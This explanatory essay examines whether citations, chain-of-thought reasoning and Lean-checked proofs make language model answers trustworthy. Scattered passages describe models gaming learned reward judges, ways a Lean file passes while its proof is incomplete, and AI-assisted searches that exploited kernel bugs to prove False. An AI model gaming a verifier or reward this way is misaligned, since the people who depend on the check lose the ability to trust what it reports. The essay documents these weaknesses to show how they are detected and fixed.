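# Whether grounding and step-by-step reasoning make language model answers trustworthy

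## What it takes for a language model's answer to deserve trust

A large language model is a computer program that answers questions by generating text. People ask these programs scientific and mathematical questions every day, and the answers often come with a written-out argument, citations to documents or, in mathematics, a proof that a second program has checked line by line. How well this support justifies believing the answer depends on how the model produced the text and on what exactly the support establishes.

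### How a language model produces text

Language models read and write in tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For example, a model may receive the word "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

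The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's numerical parameters so that it assigns high probability to the text in a very large collection. In post-training, they adjust the parameters again so that the model follows instructions and gives responses that people or automatic graders score well.

The basic loop has no step that checks a record of facts. The model produces a true statement when training has made it more probable than the false alternatives, which usually happens for facts that the training text repeats often. For rare facts, the model still produces an answer in the right form, but it may be false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real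 date is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

Kalai and colleagues give a statistical explanation that does not depend on the model generating text word by word. A model that generates text can also sort statements into true and false, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at this sorting task, on a test set that is half true statements and half random false ones. The bound has correction terms, which are small when false alternatives far outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities match actual frequencies. Birthdays are a hard case because no pattern links a person to a date. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should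 get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors.

Post-training could teach a model to output "I don't know" in such cases, but the usual scoring rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Nine of the ten prominent tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test instructions. If models are told to answer only when more than 90% confident and lose 9 points for a wrong answer, the same guess loses 8 points on average.

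Human ratings can have the same effect. Developers often train models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training on those preferences can make both right and wrong answers more polished.

Whether hallucination could disappear depends partly on how it is defined. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with a ground-truth function on every input. Kalai and colleagues counter that a program would never hallucinate if it answered only what it could with a database of answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else. The two claims are compatible because a program that says "I don't know" avoids stating a falsehood but still doesn't give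 the correct answer.

### Chain of thought and reasoning models

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it returned 2 or 3. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out, went through it letter by letter, and correctly answered 1. The task is hard partly because the model receives tokens rather than letters, and spelling the word out gets around this.

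A model's chain of thought is the steps it writes before its final answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write these steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples showed only answers. With worked examples, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

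The steps can help because they become part of the text from which the model predicts the rest. In the notation of *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), the model draws steps *r* and then an answer *a* from a joint distribution *p*(*r*, *a* | *x*), where *x* is the question. In two controls, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots in place of the steps or give its reasoning after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than answering directly, so the gain came from writing meaningful steps before the answer. The controls do not show that the steps fully describe the model's computation, and Wei and colleagues say that characterizing that computation remains an open question.

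A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Reinforcement learning means letting the model produce many outputs, scoring them, and making the high-scoring ones more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this training in detail. For each question, an early version called R1-Zero generated 16 outputs. Simple rules scored each one on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the required markers. On the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the model's average accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

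No part of that score measured whether the steps were valid. DeepSeek-AI left out learned judges of reasoning because models in large-scale training learn to score well with such judges without doing the task. R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the final R1 the developers added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance. The reasoning that users see therefore reads well partly because R1 was trained to make it readable.

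### Valid, sound, grounded, faithful

Logicians distinguish between valid and sound arguments. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises. The argument "All metals are solid at room temperature; mercury is a metal; therefore mercury is solid at room temperature" is valid but unsound. The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is false because the first premise is false.

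A correct answer can also rest on a bad argument. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the right value, 1/4, but cancelling the twos in 12/24 also gives 1/4, when the right value is 1/2. Language models make this kind of mistake too. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains of thought that ended in the right answer and found that two had reached it by coincidence. So whether the answer is right and whether the argument is sound have to be checked separately.

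An answer is grounded if it has the support of a source outside the model that a reader can check, such as a document or a set of axioms. Whether the answer is true then depends on whether the source is right. Suppose a model states that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon with the naked eye, and cites a travel guide that contains this claim. The model has cited the guide correctly, but the statement is false. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) lists errors in the source document among the ways an answer can go wrong.

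The word "faithful" is more troublesome, because researchers apply it to three different things.

A faithful *formalization* is a statement in a formal language that means what the original sentence meant. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) gives a simple example in which *x* > 0 is faithful to "*x* is positive" and *x* < 0 is not. Both are well-formed, so a computer that checks only a formula's grammar will accept either. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, stress that a statement's meaning depends partly on the surrounding mathematics and on unwritten conventions. There is also more than one right translation, so *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares a candidate formalization with the whole range of formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept. It also warns that an unfaithful candidate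 may well be provable.

A citation is *faithful* if the model actually used the source it names. Wallat and colleagues define this as requiring that the system retrieved the document, that the document supports the statement, and that it causally influenced the statement. If a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany from its training alone and then cites a retrieved page that agrees, the page supports the claim but the citation is unfaithful. The reader sees the same text as if the model had relied on the page. Some earlier papers use "faithfulness" to mean only that the source backs the claim, but that property needs a separate name and is usually called "citation support".

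Faithful *reasoning* is a chain of thought that reflects what led the model to its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that people cannot measure faithfulness by reading explanations, because they cannot see the computation and can only report what convinces them. Faithfulness is also independent of correctness, so a chain of thought that accurately reports a model's mistake is faithful even though the answer is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, and they recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

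### How much a reason is worth

These definitions sort out what can go wrong with an answer, but a reader usually wants a number: how probable is it that this answer is right, given the support that came with it? Let *H* be the hypothesis that the answer is right and *E* the observation that it came with a certain kind of support. The likelihood ratio is

P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*),

the probability of seeing that support if the answer is right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer is wrong. *E* is evidence for *H* only if the ratio is above 1. Support that accompanies right and wrong answers equally often has a ratio of exactly 1 and should change nobody's mind, however impressive it looks.

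Bayes' rule, in the odds form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives, turns the ratio into an updated degree of trust:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 70% corresponds to odds of 7 to 3.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 70% of a model's answers are right. A convincing argument accompanies 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.19. The odds go from 2.33 to 2.77, and trust rises from 70% to about 73%. Now suppose there is also a strict check, which 40% of right answers pass and only 0.2% of wrong ones. Its ratio is 200. The odds go from 2.33 to about 467, and trust rises to about 99.8%. In 10,000 answers the counts would be these:

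| Support | Right answers that have it (of 7,000) | Wrong answers that have it (of 3,000) | Probability right, with it | Probability right, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing argument | 6,650 | 2,400 | 73% | 37% |
| Strict check | 2,800 | 6 | 99.8% | 58% |

Passing the strict check is much stronger evidence because wrong answers rarely pass it, even though most right answers fail it. Failing it lowers trust only to 58%, as the last column shows, because so many right answers fail. In this example, the lack of a convincing argument lowers trust more than a convincing argument raises it.

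The final probability also depends on the starting probability. *Likelihood ratios*, a guide to medical testing for clinicians, notes that the ratio itself does not depend on how common a disease is. On questions so hard that only 10% of the answers are right, the same convincing argument would raise trust to about 12%, and the same strict check would raise it to about 96%. This assumes that the ratios stay the same as questions get harder, which they may not, since errors in a difficult argument are harder for a reader to spot.

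An explanation can reliably indicate whether an answer is correct even if it is entirely unfaithful to how the system reached that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its output by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. The highlighting explains nothing about how the system reached its output, but a user could identify the correct outputs by trusting only those with sensible-looking explanations. An accurate record of a model's reasoning, on the other hand, helps a reader judge the answer only if the reader can find the faults in that reasoning.

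### Three methods and what each has to show

Machine-checked proof comes closest to the strict check in the example. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program verifies that every step follows from the axioms. This shows that the proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means what the person asked or, in science, that the premises are true.

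Retrieval provides sources for an answer's premises. The system fetches documents, the model answers from them, and the reader gets citations to check. A citation is trustworthy only if the source supports the claim and is itself correct. Whether the model used the source is a separate question, which affects what the reader can learn from the citation about where the answer came from.

Displayed steps are the easiest of the three to get, since the model writes them anyway and they need no outside material. A reader has to ask whether each step is valid and whether the model used those steps to reach its answer. The likelihood ratio also depends on how often the same model writes equally convincing steps when its answer is wrong, which a reader cannot learn from a single chain of thought, however carefully they read it.

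## How a proof checker verifies a derivation from axioms

Ordinary mathematical proofs leave out steps that the author expects a reader to fill in, so a wrong proof can get past the reader if a missing step looks harmless. A proof assistant checks every step. Researchers who work with language models mostly use Lean, which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura created.

### Statements as types and proofs as terms

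Lean is also a programming language, and every expression in it has a type. The expression 3 has the type of natural numbers, and a program that doubles a number has the type of functions from natural numbers to natural numbers. Lean treats statements as types too, and a proof of a statement is an expression, or term, of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. To check a proof, a program works out the term's type and compares it with the statement.

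Here is a complete proof that "B and A" follows from "A and B":

```lean
theorem swap (A B : Prop) (h : A ∧ B) : B ∧ A := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line names the theorem and lets A and B stand for any two statements (`Prop` is the type of statements). It also assumes `h`, a proof of A ∧ B, where ∧ means "and". The statement to prove, B ∧ A, comes after the last colon. The word `by` introduces a list of tactics, which are commands that build the proof term. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal B ∧ A into two goals, B and A. The third line proves B with `h.right`, the second half of the pair `h`. The last line proves A with `h.left`, the first half.

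The tactics have now built the term `And.intro h.right h.left`, where `And.intro` is the rule that combines a proof of X and a proof of Y into a proof of X ∧ Y. Lean passes this term to its kernel, the small core program that decides whether to accept a proof. The kernel works through it like this:

1. By assumption, `h` has type A ∧ B.
2. So `h.right` has type B and `h.left` has type A.
3. `And.intro`, applied to a proof of B and then a proof of A, gives a term of type B ∧ A.
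4. The theorem states B ∧ A, so the types match and the kernel accepts.

Suppose the author swaps `h.right` and `h.left`. Lean stops at the third line with an error, because the goal there is B and `h.left` has type A. Even if a faulty tactic missed this and built `And.intro h.left h.right`, the kernel would compute the term's type as A ∧ B, compare it with B ∧ A and reject the term. The two statements are logically equivalent, but turning a proof of one into a proof of the other requires explicit steps.

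When the kernel compares types, it also unfolds definitions and calculates, so it treats "2 + 2 = 4" and "4 = 4" as the same statement. A short proof can therefore involve a lot of hidden work. In Breitner's discussion thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026), James Hanson gives the example of *n* + (*m* + 1) = (*n* + *m*) + 1, which has a one-line proof in Lean. The file Lean exports for an outside checker, which includes the definitions involved, is 572 lines long.

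The kernel checks the finished term, so nobody has to trust the tactics or the language model that chose them. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* gives the kernel's length as a couple of thousand lines of code. Mathlib, the shared library that most Lean proofs build on, had 283,067 theorems in July 2026.

### The three standard axioms

The swap proof needs only the kernel's built-in rules. Mathlib's theorems may also use three axioms, which Lean accepts without proof:

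- Propositional extensionality (`propext`) makes two statements equal if each implies the other. A proof can then replace one with the other inside any larger statement.
- Quotient soundness (`Quot.sound`) lets mathematicians build a new type by treating related objects as the same. On a 12-hour clock, 2 and 14 are related because they differ by 12, and the axiom makes them equal as clock numbers.
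- Choice (`Classical.choice`) supplies an element of any type that has at least one, even if nobody can say which element it is. Combined with the other two, it implies the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false.

Whether Peirce's law, ((P → Q) → P) → P, can be proved depends on that choice. The lecture uses it as an example of a well-formed statement that no constructive proof search can prove. With excluded middle, it has a short proof by cases. If P is true, the conclusion already holds. If P is false, then P → Q holds automatically, and the premise (P → Q) → P gives P.

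### How a file can compile without a full proof

Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for any proof, so people can work on one part of an argument and leave another for later. Lean warns about it but still compiles the file. The programmer jorendorff (2025) wrote a program that asks for item 3,000 of a three-item list and uses `sorry` as the proof that the item exists. The program compiled, then crashed when he ran it.

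Authors can also declare their own axioms. If a file declares the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, the kernel will accept a theorem stating it.

Another shortcut is native evaluation, in which the kernel takes the result of a calculation from ordinary compiled code. This is much faster for large calculations, but the proof depends on the compiler and on any fast replacement code in the libraries. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) used a fault in a low-level function for cutting up strings to produce a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The security company found the fault while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. Lean 4.33.1 showed its usual blue check marks beside the theorem, although the kernel had no bug.

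The check marks mean that the kernel has accepted a proof from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, they appear even if the proof uses an earlier theorem that contains `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` detects such cases by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. For `swap` the list is empty. A missing proof appears as `sorryAx`, native evaluation as `Lean.trustCompiler`, and a custom axiom under its own name. The Fermat "proof" fails this check because it depends on an extra axiom.

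An axiom report is enough to check a proof by an honest author who may have made a mistake. Deliberate deception is harder to catch, because Lean files can run programs during compilation that change how Lean interprets the theorem's statement. The Lean Language Reference puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

Lean's *Comparator* describes a stricter tool of the same name, which Lean's developers provide for such cases. The person who wants a proof writes the theorem in a trusted "challenge" file, and whoever offers a proof supplies it in a "solution" file. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer, and exports the result as data. It then checks that both files state the same theorem with the same underlying definitions and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It also runs the exported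 proof through the kernel again. Lean's public leaderboard for AI-written formal proofs accepts solutions this way.

| Problem | Blue check marks | Axiom report | Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sorry` in the theorem's own proof | Absent | Lists `sorryAx` | Rejects |
| `sorry` in an earlier theorem it uses | Present | Lists `sorryAx` | Rejects |
| Added axiom | Present | Lists the axiom | Rejects unless the challenge permits it |
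| Native evaluation | Present | Lists `Lean.trustCompiler` | Rejects |
| Proof of a different theorem | Present | Looks normal | Rejects |
| Kernel bug | Present | Can look normal | May accept |

Comparator's check is not enough when the challenge leaves a definition for the solution to fill in. Suppose a challenge asks for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, and the intended answer is "true" or "false". A solution can define its answer as the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. According to Lean's description of the tool, such answers therefore need a further check, possibly by a person.

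### Bugs in the kernel

A kernel has a soundness bug if it accepts a proof that breaks the rules of its logic. Such bugs often allow a proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof, and every other statement follows from `False`.

*Contradiction?* (Himmel, 2021) reports a contradiction in an early build of Lean 4. A library theorem stated that 1 modulo 0 is 1, but Lean also accepted by calculation that 1 modulo 0 is 0, and combining the two gave a proof that 1 = 0. Lean's report of the axioms used in the proof listed none. Mario Carneiro, a researcher who works on Lean's foundations, identified the faulty code seven minutes after Himmel's message.

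People found several more bugs in the summer of 2026, often with the help of AI. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding one that developers fixed on 22 July. Three days later Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd.

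The disproof contained no `sorry`, and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-72844* notes that the underlying proof of `False` used no axioms. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that, for certain complicated types, the kernel builds a simpler helper type and checks that instead. Parameters that the definition never used disappeared from the helper type, so the kernel never checked what was supplied for them. An earlier stage of Lean catches this error in ordinary files, but Kumar's code sent the definition straight to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a small example on 28 July, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

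The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote independently. Nanoda did not have the official kernel's bug, but that version had an unrelated one, and the disproof exploited both. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that comparator did not protect against the attack either. De Moura responded that this "is going to keep happening" (Openwall, 2026).

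The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that in August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find a bug in how the kernel remembered earlier comparisons. After finding that *a* equals *b* and *b* equals *c*, the kernel would conclude that *a* equals *c*. This inference is sound, but the kernel's test misses some true equalities, so a direct comparison of *a* and *c* could fail. The kernel's answer therefore depended on which comparisons it had already made. An OpenAI agent used this inconsistency to produce two proofs of `False`. Nanoda rejected both but accepted a false proof that exploited another bug fixed in the same release.

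Like Lean, Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had such bugs, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

The known Lean bugs do not seem to have affected ordinary mathematics. The best evidence comes from rechecking Mathlib with repaired kernels, because a proof that relied on a fixed bug would now fail. In November 2026, Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* showed that the official kernel and 24 other checkers accepted the complete library. Two checkers rejected it, and nine declined the test, crashed or ran out of time. The two rejections seem to come from faults in those checkers, since 25 others accepted the same proofs. Lean projects outside Mathlib would need to be rechecked separately.

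### Independent kernels and what remains to trust

A second kernel helps most if its code is independent of the first. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents the first complete alternative to Lean 4's official kernel. Carneiro wrote the checker in Lean so that he could also prove theorems about it, and he proved parts of it correct. It could check all of Mathlib but was 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. However, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes it as "not really an independent implementation", because Carneiro derived it from the official code. As a result, it shared the bug behind the Collatz disproof.

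Nanoda is written in another programming language and takes a different approach, and comparator can run it alongside the official kernel. By late November 2026 the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site for Lean checkers, listed 36 entries, up from five in February. The entries are written in languages ranging from Haskell to COBOL, and several are variants of one another. Fifteen, including the official kernel and nanoda, rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test set, which covers only the kinds of invalid proof that someone has already thought to include.

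Checking a proof with two kernels gives strong protection against accidental errors, since a proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger a different bug in each. It protects less well against an author, human or AI, who searches for anything that both kernels will accept, and the Collatz disproof shows that such a search can succeed.

Comparator also relies on its own code, the sandbox, the operating system and the hardware. One of the August bugs was in memory management, and exploiting it required a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. Another fix replaced old versions of an arithmetic library that could give wrong results in rare cases.

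The definitions also matter, because the kernel checks proofs about whatever they define. Mathlib sets the logarithm of 0 to 0 by convention, so that authors don't have to handle an undefined case. The formula exp(½ log *x*) equals √*x* for every positive *x*, but in Mathlib it gives 1 at *x* = 0, where the square root is 0. A theorem about the formula can be correct in Lean and still surprise a reader who assumes the textbook definition. A person also needs to check the theorem statement, since comparator can only confirm that the solution proves the theorem in the challenge file.

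### What incompleteness and undecidability imply

Any consistent system of axioms that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor refutable. This is the modern form of Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. If Lean's axioms are consistent, then some true statements about whole numbers have no Lean proof from those axioms. A new axiom can settle a particular statement, but the larger system will leave others undecided. A language model's failure to find a proof, however long it searches, therefore does not show that a statement is false.

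Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a logical system like Lean's cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Proofs in Lean can show that the kernel's code follows the logic, but they cannot show from Lean's own axioms that the logic is free of contradictions. Mathematicians have to support that claim with assumptions from outside the system.

In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that provability is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine, for every logical statement, whether a proof exists. A program could generate every possible proof in order of length and check each one. It would eventually find a proof if there were one, but otherwise it would run forever.

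Checking a written proof is much easier than finding one. If the proof spells out every step, a checker goes through a finite list and checks whether each step follows a rule. This always ends in a yes or a no, even for theorems that took centuries to prove, and neither Gödel's theorems nor undecidability prevents it.

Lean proofs leave some calculations for the kernel to fill in, so a sound kernel can reject a correct proof, though it will not accept an incorrect one. The calculation may take too long, or it may involve numbers that take up more than 128 MB, which the kernel has refused by default since August 2026. The kernel's equality test can also miss a true equality, as the August bug showed. In these cases, the proof may fail until its author adds intermediate steps.

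### What acceptance certifies

Suppose the kernel accepts a term as a proof of a formal statement *S*, and the axiom report lists a set of axioms *X*. If the kernel and the computer worked correctly, this shows only that *S* follows from *X* and the definitions in the file and its imports, by the rules of Lean's logic. For the swap theorem, *X* is empty and *S* is the statement that, for any A and B, "A and B" implies "B and A".

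## How language models find proofs that a checker accepts

Writing a formal proof of a large theorem used to take experts years. Language models can now do much of the writing. They can try steps that may be wrong because Lean, a proof checker, rejects invalid ones.

### The propose-and-check loop

A model and a proof assistant work together like this:

1. The model receives a theorem statement in Lean and writes a proof.
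2. Lean compiles the file. If the kernel accepts the proof and the axiom report is clean, the work is done.
3. Otherwise Lean returns an error message, which gives the line that failed and usually what was left to prove there.
4. The model reads the message along with its earlier attempt and writes a new version, which goes back to step 2.

Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even, and the model first writes this:

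```lean
theorem sum_even (a b : Nat) (ha : ∃ r, a = 2 * r)
    (hb : ∃ s, b = 2 * s) : ∃ t, a + b = 2 * t := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r * s, by omega⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exists". The two `obtain` lines name the halves of the numbers *r* and *s*, so *a* = 2*r* and *b* = 2*s*. The last line sets *t* = *r* × *s* and calls `omega`, a tactic for simple whole-number arithmetic, to confirm that *a* + *b* = 2*t*. This is false when *a* is 2 and *b* is 4, because *r* × *s* is then 2, so 2*t* is 4 while *a* + *b* is 6. So `omega` fails and Lean reports an error on the last line. The model can then replace `r * s` with `r + s`, and Lean accepts the proof.

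Models make things up in Lean, just as they do in ordinary text. A proof may use a lemma that doesn't exist or include a step that doesn't follow. Lean rejects such a proof, so the mistake wastes only one attempt, whereas in an essay it could reach the reader. A model that is wrong 99% of the time can therefore still be a source of correct proofs, as long as wrong proofs almost never pass the check.

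### What repeated attempts achieve

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Here (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that all *k* attempts fail. With *p* = 2%, ten attempts give an 18% chance of a proof, 100 give 87% and 200 give 98%. Lean identifies the valid proof, so the user doesn't have to.

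The checker has to be strict because repeated attempts raise the chance that it accepts a wrong argument, as well as the chance that the model finds a proof. If a weaker checker lets a wrong argument through in 1% of attempts, the same formula gives a 63% chance that it accepts at least one in 100 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, because they come from the same model, which may miss the same idea every time. The chance *p* that an attempt succeeds also varies widely between theorems. If a proof needs an idea that the model can't come up with, *p* is close to zero and more attempts help very little.

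### Searching by tactic and by lemma

The simplest method is whole-proof generation, in which the model writes a complete proof and Lean checks it. Each attempt takes only one run of the model, but a single mistake in a long proof makes Lean reject all of it.

Tree search checks the proof as it grows. The search program gives the model the current goal and the available assumptions, and the model suggests several tactics. Lean runs each of them. Some fail at once, and others produce new goals, which become branches of the tree. The program then chooses a branch to continue, often with the help of a second learned model that estimates how close each branch is to a finished proof. After a bad step, the program discards one tactic instead of a whole proof, but it has to call the model and Lean many more times.

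A third method splits the theorem into lemmas. The model first writes a sketch, in which it states the lemmas, leaves their proofs as `sorry`, and derives the theorem from them. Lean can check this derivation before any of the lemmas have been proved. Suppose there are ten lemmas and the model has a 50% chance of proving each one in a single attempt. An attempt to prove all ten at once succeeds about once in 1,024 tries. Proving them separately takes two attempts per lemma on average, or 20 short attempts in total.

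When a model splits a proof into lemmas, it may state one that is false. Lean will still accept a proof sketch that uses the false lemma, and the model can then waste a great deal of effort trying to prove it.

### Training on the checker's verdict

The reinforcement learning used to train DeepSeek-R1 scored the final answer, so a chain of thought with an invalid step could still earn the full reward. In Lean, developers can reward the proof itself only when Lean's kernel accepts it.

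Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined such training with tree search. Its developers used a language model to translate ordinary problems into millions of Lean statements. Mistranslations did little harm, because a mistranslated statement still gave AlphaProof something to prove or disprove. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after people had translated them into Lean. It needed up to three days for a problem, while contestants have nine hours for all six. For the hardest problems, it also generated variants and trained on them before returning to the originals.

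DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from 2025, relied on lemmas. A large general model wrote the sketches and a smaller one filled in the missing proofs, which then became training data. On miniF2F, a standard test of mostly competition problems, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 82.4% of the problems with 32 attempts each and 88.9% with 8,192. The 256-fold increase in attempts added only 6.5 percentage points because the remaining problems had a very small *p*.

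### Open problems

By 2026 general-purpose models could write Lean well enough to work on research mathematics. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten results on problems where no one had made progress on the main question for at least a decade. They include new limits on how densely equal spheres can fill high-dimensional space, and the first known example of a "non-sofic" group. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, and people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts. The model translated the arguments into Lean afterwards, so the formal proofs confirmed results it had already found.

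noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post, describes the published files. The ten main files contain no `sorry`, no added axioms and no native evaluation. OpenAI lists twelve formal statements that a reader would have to compare with the claims, and it gives their review status as "agent-reviewed".

Mathematicians have started to examine the results. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester who runs a website on Paul Erdős's problems, considers two of the problems that OpenAI's model solved, numbers 146 and 183, to be famous in their field. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, counts solving them among the events that mark a turning point for AI in mathematics. But Scientific American reported that many experts grew frustrated as they read the paper, and it described the model as far behind humans in academic rigour.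 A Lean proof cannot settle such complaints, because the kernel does not check how a paper treats earlier work or how well it explains its ideas.

OpenAI says the tokens needed to find all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, or $200 per solution. However, Willison (2026) points out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a blog post on the announcement, that OpenAI did not disclose how many problems the model had tried without success. Without that number, readers can't calculate the model's success rate.

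Adamczewski, of the research institute Epoch AI, and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to supply it. They fixed the list of problems in advance, gave every model the same budget and reported all the failures. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website, and required that a human solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. For each conjecture, the model must prove either the statement or its negation in Lean, so it can solve a false conjecture by disproving it. A few might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

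The model works alone for up to 72 hours, with a budget of $300 per conjecture. It can run Lean, use computer algebra software and search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Comparator then checks the proof on a separate system that the model cannot alter. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 settled none.

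Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and in these it settled three more:

| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

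Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also has this property, but its largest member is 7 rather than 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of such a set with *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra's proof disproves this by showing that for any fraction, however small, some such set has a largest member below that fraction of 2^*n*.

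The attempts also show that *p* varies widely between conjectures. Astra succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on these five conjectures and in none of 172 attempts on 56 others. If all 192 attempts had had the same chance of success, about 7%, Astra would have been expected to settle about a dozen conjectures instead of five. More attempts might still settle some of the rest, because a conjecture that Astra can prove in one attempt out of three will remain unproved after three attempts 30% of the time.

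The two successes in the main run together cost $465, but the whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution. Across all attempts, Epoch spent more than $220,000 to settle five conjectures. These costs are much higher than OpenAI's $200 per result, mainly because they include the failures. The problems also differ, so one cannot infer from the comparison how many failures OpenAI had in addition to its ten results.

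### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. Early in September 2026, Anthropic released a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days in August. Each agent was a copy of the model that worked on its own part of the task and could run software.

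The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. Anthropic then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). Prove2Me keeps a shared graph that links each theorem statement to the statements its proof uses. An agent can pick any unproved statement and prove it by assuming the statements it depends on, while other agents work on those. This is the lemma method on a very large scale. The final proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, more than five times as many lines as Mathlib.

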